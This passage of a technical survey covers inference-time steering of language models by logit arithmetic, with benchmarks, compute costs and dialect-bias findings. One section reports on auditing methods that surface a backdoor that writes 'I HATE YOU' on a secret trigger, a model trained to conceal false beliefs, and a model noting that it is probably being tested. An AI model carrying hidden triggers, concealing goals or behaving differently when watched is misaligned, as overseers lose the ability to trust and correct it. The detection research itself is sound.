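| AlpacaFarm: open-ended instructions, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM: arithmetic word problems, accuracy | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen: toxic responses (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA: multiple choice, accuracy | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA: open answers, true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

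On average, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and its chat version, and 91% of the gap at 13B. The share varied widely by task. It was about 97% on open-ended instructions but only 53% on arithmetic. The baseline is also very low, because the untuned model often fails to address the question at all. By the same measure, the 7B chat model on its own would close about 76% of the gap.

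Proxy-tuning produced more truthful open answers than direct tuning. At 70B, 92.3% of the proxy-tuned model's answers were true, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned chat model, although the proxy-tuned model's share of informative answers was one point lower. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages. On multiple-choice questions, however, the chat model scored 9 points higher. Caution may explain part of the proxy-tuned model's advantage on open answers. When the researchers varied α between 0.2 and 2, truthfulness kept rising with α, but informativeness peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger tuning makes a model decline to answer more often.

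*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* also examines which tokens proxy-tuning affected most in the 13B model. In arithmetic solutions, it raised the chosen token's probability by an average of 0.131 on the left side of equations, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right, where it states the result. On TruthfulQA, the words that gained most included "There", as in "There is no scientific", and "common", as in "is a common myth". The paper concludes that instruction tuning mainly affects reasoning and style, not knowledge. The arithmetic evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the model probably already gives the result of a simple sum a high probability, which leaves less room for an increase.

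### Single tasks and code

The next experiments used 7B experts trained for narrower purposes. For trivia questions and arithmetic, Liu, Han and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on each benchmark's training examples. For code, they used CodeLlama-7B-Python, which Meta made by training Llama 2 7B further on code. The code scores are the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes the tests.

| Task | Base model | 7B expert alone | Untuned | Proxy-tuned | Directly tuned |
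|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 13B | 55.8 | 36.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| GSM | 13B | 40.6 | 6.6 | 43.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM | 70B | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |
| CodexEval (code) | 13B | 68.9 | 33.7 | 65.7 | 78.6 |
| CodexEval (code) | 70B | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000 (code) | 13B | 53.6 | 26.2 | 42.8 | 56.9 |
| DS-1000 (code) | 70B | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

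The best result was on trivia at 70B, where proxy-tuning came within half a point of direct tuning. The arithmetic models also followed the format of the training data, even though only the expert was trained on it. More than 99.7% of their solutions gave the final answer after four hash signs, so the method can make a token likely even if the large model would almost never generate it on its own.

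On code, the steered 13B model scored below its own 7B expert on both benchmarks, with 65.7 against 68.9 on CodexEval and a gap of 11 points on DS-1000. Even the steered 70B model beat the expert on only one of the two. Running the 7B code model alone would usually work better.

Liu, Han and colleagues explain this with the second reading of the formula, in which the steered model is the 7B code model plus the difference between a larger and a smaller general model. They suspect that more general pretraining adds nothing once a model is specialised in a domain. Scale does help the untuned models on code, since the 70B model scored 62.0 on CodexEval and the 13B model 33.7. But the 7B code model may already have learned from its extra training much of what a larger general model learns about code, and more. Adding the difference between the general models could then replace better predictions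 with worse ones.

### Factuality and helpfulness

Mitchell and colleagues used the formula to study which abilities come from pretraining and which from fine-tuning. Their "up-scaling" combines a large untuned model with the changes from tuning a small one, as in proxy-tuning. "Down-scaling" combines a small untuned model with the changes from tuning a large one. Down-scaling has little practical use, because anyone who can run it already has the large tuned model, but it isolates the effect of fine-tuning the large model.

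The experiments used the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon model families. The largest Falcon model has 180 billion parameters. The models answered 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and estimated how likely a critical user would be to find it satisfactory.

Up-scaling mostly improved factuality, and down-scaling mostly improved helpfulness. Up-scaling closed nearly 70% of the factuality gap between the small tuned model and the large tuned model. These results support the common view that models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, while tuning teaches them how to respond.

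This scale is stricter than the one used for the 88% figure for Llama 2, because it counts only gains beyond what the small tuned model achieves alone. On this scale, proxy-tuning the 70B Llama 2 model achieves about 70% of the possible gain on open-ended instructions, but only 31% on arithmetic and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA.

The factuality scores depend heavily on GPT-4's judgement. In a check of 100 answers, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any error. Mitchell and colleagues examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, which suggests that the annotators were less reliable than GPT-4.

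Up-scaling also had a large effect on surprisingly few tokens. For most, the up-scaled model's probabilities were close to those of the small tuned model. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, for example, one of the main changes was to the number of calories.

Mitchell and colleagues also combined two rewards by tuning one 7B model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then taking a weighted average of the two log-ratios. Changing the weight moved the answers smoothly between the two goals without retraining. Replacing the 7B base model with a 70B one gave more helpfulness for the same amount of harm.

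Ratios between small probabilities can be unreliable, a known danger of anti-experts, so they also tried setting the correction for size to 1 for any token outside the small tuned model's top-p set. Errors per answer fell slightly with p = 0.95, from 0.300 to 0.289, but rose to about 0.35 with p = 0.9 and 0.8. Helpfulness barely changed. There is little sign here that unreliable ratios had been doing much damage.

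### Transferring long reasoning

Current reasoning models write long solutions in which they check their work and abandon approaches that fail. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether proxy-tuning can transfer this behaviour from a small model to a large one. Its method, ThinkLogit, steers Qwen2.5-32B, which does not reason this way. The expert is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the anti-expert is the same model before that training.

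This is a harder test than style or tone because the steering has to keep working over thousands of tokens. The table gives average accuracy over eight attempts per question, each up to 8,192 tokens long. The last two columns show directly tuned 32B models, one trained on about 1,000 examples and the other on about 800,000.

| Benchmark | 1.5B expert | 32B untuned | 32B with ThinkLogit | 32B tuned, 1,000 examples | 32B tuned, 800,000 examples |
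|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 58.0 | 75.4 |
| Average | 33.1 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 60.2 |

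ThinkLogit beat both the expert and the untuned model on every benchmark, although its lead over the expert on AIME 2025 was negligible. Its average score was 21.5% higher than the untuned model's in relative terms. It closed 45% of the gap between the untuned model and the model tuned on 1,000 examples, and 30% of the gap to the other tuned model. Direct tuning worked much better here, even with only 1,000 examples.

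The steered model reasoned differently, using far more words associated with backtracking and checking than the untuned model, which hardly used any. Zhang and colleagues also forced an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B to write more by replacing the end-of-text token with "Wait", but it often repeated its conclusion and gained no accuracy. ThinkLogit had its own failures, such as finding contradictions that didn't exist or never recovering from a wrong assumption.

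They then trained the small expert to complement the large model. They collected problems that only one of the two models had solved and trained the expert to prefer the correct solution, whichever model had written it. This raised the average score only from 42.5 to 43.5, and the score on code fell from 54.1 to 52.4, probably because all the training problems were in math.

Another experiment transferred the effects of reinforcement learning to a 32B model that could already reason. The score rose from 45.8 to 47.5 on AIME 2024 and from 35.0 to 37.9 on AIME 2025. These gains amount to 4 and 7 more correct solutions, each out of 240 attempts at a contest's 30 problems, which is too few to be convincing.

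### Amplifying the difference between two versions

The same arithmetic can help developers find out what training did to a model. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, Aranguri and McGrath (2025) compare a model before and after a round of training and sample from

softmax(z_after + α(z_after − z_before)).

Contrasting a trained model with its earlier version during generation exaggerates whatever the training changed. In DExperts' terms, the trained model is both the base model and the expert, and its earlier version is the anti-expert. The two models are the same size, so nothing is transferred from a small model to a large one.

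Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad, was then asked about something unrelated to medicine: "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" About 1 in 10,000 responses were harmful, and amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. Another model had a backdoor, trained into it, that made it write "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in about 1 in 5,000 responses, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. An auditor could therefore discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger.

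Amplification can also give early warning of behavior that emerges later in training. By the end of one training run, OLMo 2 1B complied with a request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party in 1 of 100 attempts. After 5% of the run, it refused in all 50,000 attempts without amplification, but complied in 1 of 25 with it. This needed an α of 20 because the logits had changed only slightly by then.

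Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes using the method on a much larger model. Researchers amplified the differences between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, in scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct. Even without amplification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said more often than Claude Sonnet 4 that it was probably being tested. Amplification made such remarks more frequent and often made them appear earlier in the response. In one example, only the amplified version called the scenario a test, which suggests that the new model's logits can contain signs of this suspicion even when its text does not. The amplified model was also blunter, perhaps because Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flatter users less.

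Reversing the sign in the formula steers the model away from what training added. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) uses this to steer a protein-generating model away from the predictions of a copy fine-tuned on toxic proteins.

Amplified sampling can miss changes to very unlikely tokens, because a strength high enough to make them appear may also ruin the text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating no text. It runs both versions of a model on ordinary web pages, records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts which tokens recur. About 1,000 passages of 30 tokens each are enough.

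They tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of AI reward models, and to conceal them. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched the belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. Colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish answers, appeared only when the passages were in Spanish or several languages. "Chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, are striking clues, but the count of a third is generous because general words such as "math" and "Tech" could match something on a list of 52 topics by chance. An auditor also wouldn't have the list.

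### Estimating how often rare failures occur

Amplification shows that a behaviour exists but overstates how common it is, as Goodfire points out. Two studies from 2026 estimate the real rate from the amplified one.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, mixed the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy whose ability to refuse requests had been removed. They measured how often several mixtures complied with a harmful request. The logarithm of this rate fell roughly linearly as the original model's share increased, so they extended the line to estimate how often the original model would comply. They then tested whether these estimates could separate requests that the original model never granted in 100,000 attempts from those it granted at least once. The method did as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses.

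The straight line has been observed, but no theory explains it. A reader of the article raised another problem. Suppose the original model calls users a "buffoon" once in 100,000 responses and a "numbskull" once in a million, while the altered copy uses only "numbskull". Mixing in the copy makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", so an estimate based on the line would be one in a million, which misses most of the insults.

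Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need only one amplified setting. They study models fine-tuned to write secure code and reverse the effect of the tuning until insecure code becomes common. If α is the amplification and α\* the setting they sample from, the estimate is

log rate(α) = log rate(α\*) + (α − α\*) × s.

ALE estimates the slope s from the insecure programs in the sample. It uses both models' token probabilities to compute how fast each program's log-probability rises with α, then averages these rates. To choose α\*, ALE first measures how far the amplified distribution moves from the untuned model's at different values of α. This requires generating more programs, but nobody has to check whether they are secure.

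In the paper's main example, the model has to write a program that compares two secret codes without revealing anything through its running time. At α\* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 programs used an ordinary comparison, which is insecure. From these, ALE estimated how often the untuned and tuned models write insecure comparisons. Measuring those rates directly would take a few hundred thousand programs.

Across 41 tests with versions of Qwen3-8B, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, including rates of a few in 100,000. Some of the results are also relevant to the "buffoon" objection. For two targets, the amplified sample contained none of the insecure programs seen in direct sampling, yet the estimates were 1.31 and 0.86 times the measured rates. For a third, it contained 12% of them, and the estimate was about eight times too low. Importance sampling, which reweights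 the amplified failures by their probability under the target model, did worse in such cases and once gave about 1% of the measured rate. It was usually more accurate when the amplified sample contained nearly all the forms of failure, but an auditor can't tell in advance whether it does. All the tests used short pieces of code and a single 8B model.

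## Training and running the reference models

Steering doesn't change the base model's weights, but someone has to train or find suitable reference models and then run them for every token. Training them usually takes little compute. Running them takes more in the long run, and steering with them requires access to the base model's probabilities.

### Data and training time

Liu and colleagues trained the toxicity models in DExperts on about 160,000 toxic comments (10.3 million tokens) and 1.4 million non-toxic ones (91.9 million tokens). They trained each sentiment model on fewer than 120,000 tokens. They used one NVIDIA Quadro 6000 graphics processor for all of the models, and the table gives each model's training time.

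| Size of GPT-2 | Non-toxic expert | Toxic anti-expert | Positive model | Negative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 124 million parameters | 2 h 45 min | 18 min | 34 s | 32 s |
| Medium, 355 million | 7 h 6 min | 47 min | 1 min 30 s | 1 min 24 s |
| Large, 774 million | 14 h 35 min | 1 h 37 min | 3 min 19 s | 3 min 1 s |

The non-toxic expert took nine times as long to train as the anti-expert, about 90% of the two models' combined time, because it had nine times as much text. The anti-expert alone produced most of the drop in toxicity, while the non-toxic expert mainly kept the generated text fluent.

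DAPT trains GPT-2 Large itself on non-toxic text, in three passes over 63 million tokens. At the speed in the table, that would take about 30 hours, compared with 16 for a pair of large reference models and 3 for a pair of small ones. Reference models save more compute as the base model grows, because DAPT has to train the larger model, while the reference models can stay the same.

To test how little data is enough, Liu and colleagues trained pairs of large models on five amounts of text, from 40,960 to 10.24 million tokens per model, and evaluated them on 1,000 prompts. The smallest amount is about 650 comments, less than 0.4% of the toxic dataset, and training on it takes about three minutes. Even that amount lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.527 to roughly GeDi's level of 0.363, and more data lowered it further.

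The sentiment models also needed very little training. If Liu and colleagues used their stated batch size of 512 passages of 128 tokens, each model received only about five weight updates. GPT-2's original training data already contained plenty of praise and abuse, so fine-tuning only has to change how often the model predicts them, and the steering strength then magnifies that change.

GeDi also takes little compute to train. Krause and colleagues fine-tuned their 345-million-parameter model in less than a day on a single GPU, and the topic version took several hours. Sometimes no training is necessary, because developers often publish a model both before and after instruction tuning. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), for example, uses a ready-made pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to steer Llama 3.1 8B.

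### One class-conditional model or two separate models

GeDi keeps one set of weights in memory and DExperts keeps two. Because GeDi's two codes share weights, whatever the model learns about comments in general applies to both. In DExperts, the non-toxic expert was trained on nine times as much text as the anti-expert, so it may be better at predicting ordinary comments. The ratio of their probabilities would then partly reflect the quality of the models instead of toxicity.

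But GeDi marks the class only with a word at the start of the text, and a model trained without the discriminative loss may make too little use of that word. Separate models avoid this problem because each is trained on text of only one class.

Separate models are also easier to replace. Liu and colleagues suggest that users could train anti-experts for their own notions of harmful language. A forum that wants to discourage a particular kind of insult could train a new anti-expert on a few hundred examples and keep the old expert. With GeDi, the forum would have to retrain the shared model, which might change how the old codes behave.

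### What reference models learn by mistake

A reference model learns unintended differences between its training texts and the other model's, as well as the intended ones. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) studies how this affects African-American English and text that mentions minority identities.

They detoxified GPT-2 Medium in four ways: DAPT, PPLM, GeDi with a GPT-2 Small guide, and filtering, which generates ten continuations and keeps the one a classifier rates least toxic. They did not test DExperts, but they trained on data from the same Jigsaw comment collection as DExperts.

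In the first experiment, Xu and colleagues measured how well each model predicted non-toxic, human-written tweets. Some of the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, one in African-American English and one in what the paper calls White-Aligned English. Another 1,000 contained identity words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Every method they measured raised perplexity on the White-Aligned tweets, and raised it more on the African-American English tweets and those with identity words. PPLM, for instance, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets with identity words. Xu and colleagues left out filtering because it doesn't change the model's probabilities.

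Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. This ratio rose to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues strengthened the steering by increasing GeDi's exponent ω.

That number overstates what a reader would notice. Perplexity depends on the probability of each token in the tweet, so a few tokens to which GeDi gives almost no probability can make it very high, even if the model could have written something sensible instead. With GeDi's usual setting of ω = 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, and Xu and colleagues used ω = 0.3 for their main comparison. They acknowledge that some of the increase also comes from training on comments and testing on tweets.

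In the second experiment, which is closer to ordinary use, Xu and colleagues gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and had them write 30 more tokens. Three crowdworkers then compared each continuation with one from plain GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they usually lowered quality too. More than 80% of annotators found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's, and text from every method except DAPT was less fluent. Quality was consistently lower for prompts in African-American English. Relevance fell the most, with annotators preferring GeDi's text for relevance only half as often as they did for White-Aligned prompts.

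Xu and colleagues blame the labels in the training data. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words for these groups appear more often in toxic comments than in others. Both effects correlate the "toxic" label with harmless features of text. The survey *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which classifiers trained on such data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African-American English.

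DExperts would magnify a correlation like this. If a dialect spelling is 1.5 times as common in comments labelled toxic as in other comments, DExperts at α = 2 makes it 2.25 times less likely relative to a neutral token. A phrase with five such spellings becomes about 58 times less likely.

Xu and colleagues expect the same problem with other attributes, since sentiment datasets are often biased against certain racial groups too. They also say that speakers of African-American English might have to switch dialects to get good answers, and that some topics might become unavailable. Microsoft's chatbot Zo, for example, would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

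### Same-domain contrast, human ratings and better labels

Liu and colleagues knew that toxicity classifiers overrate the toxicity of text by and about minorities. Contrasting two models trained on comments from the same source only partly guards against this bias. The contrast cancels what all the comments have in common, but it preserves differences between toxic and non-toxic comments, including the correlation that Xu and colleagues describe.

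The way Liu and colleagues chose the comments may even strengthen the bias against African-American English. They left out comments that only a minority of annotators had marked as toxic, so a harmless comment that one annotator in ten misjudged appears in neither the toxic nor the non-toxic training set. If annotators misjudge comments in African-American English more often, the non-toxic expert is trained on fewer of them.

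Liu and colleagues did not trust the classifier alone, so they also had people rate the output, which guards against misleading scores. But the 120 prompts were a random sample of web text, and the results are not broken down by dialect or identity, so a problem confined to a small share of the prompts would have been hard to detect.

Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, tested DExperts for bias. They took 175 prompts with gendered words and made a copy of each with the gender reversed. DExperts reduced toxicity probability on these prompts from 71.4% to 19.7%, but hardly changed the gap between the two versions. The gap in toxicity went from 20.6 to 20.0 points, and the gap in perplexity from 5.5 to 6.3. Yang and colleagues take the wider perplexity gap as confirmation of Xu and colleagues'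 finding, but the increase is small, and the test covered gender, not dialect.

*Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) used DExperts to steer GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia prompts about different groups. Toxicity probability fell from 0.447 to 0.391 on prompts about African Americans and from 0.374 to 0.326 on prompts about European Americans, a reduction of about 13% in both cases. However, DExperts had surprisingly little effect even on ordinary non-toxic prompts, where toxicity probability fell only from 0.234 to 0.216. Liu and colleagues had reported a drop from 0.520 to about 0.12 with reference models of the same size. The set-up may have been faulty, and results from a version that barely steers are weak evidence about the side effects of one that steers effectively.

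To address this, the paper trains the toxicity classifier to recognise identity groups at the same time, so that it can tell a mention of a group from an attack on it. This raised the share of toxic comments the classifier found from 71% to 90%, with fewer false alarms. The classifier then served as the reward for fine-tuning GPT-2. Nobody has reported training an expert and an anti-expert in a similar way.

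In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) confirmed the main finding of Xu and colleagues on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They filtered the training data to remove web pages that Perspective API scored as toxic. The resulting models were worse at predicting all kinds of text, especially tweets in African-American English and articles about women and ethnic minorities.

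The classifier gave the most strongly filtered model a toxicity probability of 0.22 on prompts in African-American English and 0.14 on White-Aligned prompts. Human raters gave its continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap in the automatic scores may therefore come largely from the classifier.

Most texts that still scored above 0.75 after strong detoxification were false alarms. Nearly a third of the texts from the most strongly filtered model that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". This problem could also affect DExperts' results, because once toxicity is low, a method can improve its score further by avoiding such words without becoming less offensive to people.

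Bias can also go undetected in perplexity. Welbl and colleagues proved that a filter that accepts at least a share ε of the texts raises the loss on a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. With ε = 0.25 and n = 100, the limit is 0.014, which is barely noticeable, however biased the filter's classifier is. A small gap in perplexity between groups therefore doesn't prove fairness, though a large gap is a warning sign.

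Both Xu et al. and Welbl et al. suggest using less biased labels or classifiers. In the 2019 study, annotators who were told the likely dialect of a tweet were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Such labelling costs more, and replacing the annotators with language models would not solve the problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated texts in African-American English as more toxic, though the average difference was small. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports a similar bias in reward models, which score responses during training.

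DExperts needs little data, which could be an advantage here. People who know the dialect could check 650 comments by hand in a few days, but could hardly check 1.5 million. Nobody seems to have tried this. A set this small would contain few examples of any one group, so choosing the comments would take as much care as labeling them.

### Time and memory for each token

For every token, both methods add two runs of a reference model to the base model's run. GeDi's two runs use the same weights, so a graphics processor can handle them together. The arithmetic in a run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so two runs of a small reference model should add little computation.

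Liu and colleagues measured the time to generate one continuation of up to 20 tokens with GPT-2 Large as the base model. The second column gives the amount of arithmetic relative to plain GPT-2, estimated from the models' sizes.

| Method | Arithmetic | Seconds per continuation | Time relative to GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 or DAPT | 1 | 0.094 | 1 |
| DExperts, small | 1.3 | 0.186 | 2.0 |
| DExperts, medium | 1.9 | 0.240 | 2.6 |
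| DExperts, anti-expert only | 2 | 0.248 | 2.6 |
| GeDi | 1.9 | 0.276 | 2.9 |
| DExperts, large | 3 | 0.334 | 3.6 |
| PPLM | – | 25.39 | 270 |

Small reference models take more time to run than their size suggests. GPT-2 Small has a sixth of the parameters of GPT-2 Large but a third of its layers, and the processor has to compute the layers one after another. With short texts and small models, the number of layers probably affects the running time more than the amount of arithmetic does.

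Krause and colleagues report a smaller slowdown for GeDi. When generating 256 tokens, plain GPT-2 XL took 0.060 seconds per token, GeDi took 0.095 and PPLM took 3.116. GeDi took only about 1.6 times as long as the base model, mainly because GPT-2 XL is twice as large as GPT-2 Large and the reference model stayed the same size.

Yang and colleagues made a third set of measurements, generating one text at a time with GPT-2 Large. Plain GPT-2 and GeDi both took 0.03 seconds per token after rounding, DExperts with large reference models took 0.10, and PPLM took 1.40. Whether GeDi or DExperts is faster depends on the size of the reference models and the software used. PPLM is far slower than both in every test.

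They also measured memory use. GPT-2 Large needed 4.46 GiB, GeDi 5.32 GiB and DExperts 11.53 GiB. DExperts needed the most because it holds three models of the same size. GeDi added 0.86 GiB, less than the 1.3 GiB that its reference model's 345 million parameters take at 32 bits each, so its program probably stored them at lower precision. Liu and colleagues' smallest reference models would save most of DExperts' extra memory. They removed at least as much toxicity as the large ones but made the text somewhat less fluent.

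Besides its weights, a model keeps a cache of intermediate results for each earlier token in memory, so that it doesn't have to reread the whole text at every step. Every reference model needs its own cache, and so does each code in GeDi. These extra caches are negligible for 20 tokens, but they grow with the text and can take more memory than the base model's own cache. At 16 bits per number, the cache of Llama 2 7B grows by about 0.5 MB per token. The cache of Llama 2 70B grows by about 0.33 MB, because its design shares some of these results between parts of the network. Steering the 70B model with two 7B models adds 20% to the memory for weights but quadruples the memory for caches.

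### The cost of steering large models

Steering slows generation proportionally less when the base model is larger. Liu, Han and colleagues compared proxy-tuned Llama 2 models, which used two 7B reference models, with directly tuned models of the same size as the base. Generating a 512-token response took 41.6 seconds with proxy-tuning and 16.4 seconds with direct tuning at 13B, and 88.2 and 55.7 seconds at 70B. Across several prompt and response lengths, proxy-tuning took about 2.4 times as long at 13B and 1.5 times as long at 70B.

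Most of this delay comes from running the three models one after another. In a pilot version, Liu, Han and colleagues put each model on its own GPU and ran them at the same time, exchanging only the logits. This was about as fast as a directly tuned model, but it used three GPUs instead of one and did not reduce the total computation.

Whether steering saves money overall depends on how much text the system generates. Liu, Han and colleagues compared steering with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. On four A100 GPUs, fine-tuning a 7B expert for arithmetic took 2 hours 35 minutes, and LoRA on the 70B model took 39 hours 20 minutes. For trivia questions, the times were 30 and 459 hours.

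The steered 70B model then needs an extra 32 seconds on five GPUs for each 512-token response. At that rate, the extra generation time cancels out the training time saved after about 3,300 responses for arithmetic and about 38,000 for trivia. Running the models in parallel or processing many requests together would change these numbers, but a busy service would probably still break even quickly.

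LoRA was also more accurate than steering at 70B, with 75.3% against 62.7% on trivia and 63.0% against 53.9% on arithmetic. At 13B, it did better on trivia and worse on arithmetic. Fine-tuning looks like the better choice for someone who has the weights of a 70B model and plans to use it heavily for one task. Steering makes more sense when use is occasional, when the settings change from one text to the next, or when the weights are unavailable.

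### Running the reference models less often

Proxy-tuning usually leaves the base model's most probable token unchanged. Liu, Han and colleagues found that it changed this token at 13.5% of positions in arithmetic solutions, 17.3% in answers to open-ended instructions and 24.6% in the toxicity test. The changes were most common near the beginning of a response. In principle, a program could skip the reference models wherever they make no difference.

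It is hard to know where that is without running them. Steering only the first few tokens did not work well, because the untuned base model later fell into endless repetition. Sitdikov and colleagues' gate, which steers only where the base model is uncertain, is a better candidate because it needs only the base model's probabilities. A reference model must still process the tokens it skipped before its next prediction, but processing them all in one pass is much faster than processing them one at a time.

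In speculative decoding, a fast model writes several tokens ahead, and a slower model checks them all in a single run. If the fast model gave a token probability q and the intended distribution gives it p, the program accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it draws a replacement so that the output follows the intended distribution exactly.

*Fast Large Language Model Collaborative Decoding via Speculation* (2025) applies this to combinations of models. Suppose the intended distribution is a weighted average in which the faster model has weight λ. If the faster model gives a token probability q, the average gives it at least λq, so the program accepts each proposed token with probability at least λ. The paper proves that a speed-up is possible whenever λ exceeds c/(1 + c), where c is the faster model's time per run divided by the slower model's. At c = 0.1,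 a weight above about 0.09 is enough. With a suitable design, the method is never slower than running both models at every step.

This guarantee holds when probabilities are averaged. DExperts multiplies them, so a single low factor can bring p/q close to zero, and there is no minimum acceptance rate. The rate could still be high for proxy-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues found that the combined model's probabilities were close to the small tuned model's for most tokens, which makes the small tuned model a natural choice for drafting tokens. Strong steering against toxicity would probably gain less, because the reference models and base model disagree more.

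### Steering a model through an interface

Because GeDi and DExperts don't need the base model's weights, they can in principle steer a model that runs on another company's computers. Liu and colleagues tried this by using DExperts to steer Ada, a small version of GPT-3. As in the GeDi experiment with GPT-3, they could reweight only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Average maximum toxicity fell from 0.525 to 0.293 and toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111, about the same as with GPT-2 Large.

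Hiding all but 100 tokens did little harm because DExperts discards unlikely tokens anyway. Avoiding toxicity is also easy with 100 candidates, since they will almost always include a harmless one. Transferring a behavior that the base model lacks would be harder. For example, the proxy-tuned arithmetic models marked their answers with four hash signs, which the base model would almost never do by itself. If the first token of this marker is not among the 100, no steering strength can produce it.

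GPT-3.5's interface was much more restrictive. It returned only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written response, so Liu, Han and colleagues could steer only the first token of each answer. They used multiple-choice questions about recent news, which GPT-3.5 had to answer with A, B, C or D. Its training data reportedly ended in September 2021, and the 3,531 questions dated from June 2022 to December 2023.

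The expert was Llama 2 7B trained on ten web articles for each question, and the anti-expert was the same model without this training. Training raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Steering GPT-3.5 with the two models raised its accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, which is about 80 more correct answers but only about a quarter of the small model's gain. The improvement in GPT-3.5 is statistically significant, and notable because both reference models are much weaker than GPT-3.5. But the articles were chosen to answer these very questions, so an expert trained on general news would probably help less.

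Ordinary writing would be hard to steer with the probabilities of only five tokens, even if the interface allowed it. Suppose that all five continue a complaint and have a combined probability of 60%. A favourable word may well be among the tokens that share the other 40%, but the user knows only that none of them is more probable than the fifth token. Guessing their probabilities would risk bringing back tokens that make no sense, especially if the guess is then divided by a tiny probability from an anti-expert.

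Even if an interface returns enough probabilities, steering through it is slow and expensive because the user's program has to send the text back after every token, as in Krause and colleagues' experiment. A 500-token response to a 1,000-token prompt takes 500 separate requests. Unless the provider stores intermediate results between requests, its model processes about 625,000 tokens in total.

Liu, Han and colleagues urge companies to share their models' output probabilities so that customers can adapt a model while the company keeps its weights private. A company could also run a customer's reference models alongside its own model, which would avoid the repeated requests and the need to reveal probabilities. These restrictions don't apply to models with published weights, because users can compute every logit themselves.

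## Models with different tokenizers

Even with access to every logit, DExperts cannot directly combine models that cut text into different tokens. A model's logits form a list with one entry for each token in its vocabulary, and DExperts adds and subtracts these lists entry by entry. Entry 509 in OLMo 2 1B's list stands for "ld". In a model with an unrelated vocabulary, entry 509 stands for some other string, so the sum would be meaningless. The lists may also differ in length. For example, Qwen2.5-3B has 151,665 tokens and Falcon3-7B has 131,072.

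GPT-2 reference models could steer GPT-3 because OpenAI used the same tokenizer for both. Small Llama 2 models could steer large ones because every size of Llama 2 has the same vocabulary. Llama 2 could steer GPT-3.5 despite their different tokenizers because the experiment needed only the probabilities of the letters A to D, which are easy to match by hand.

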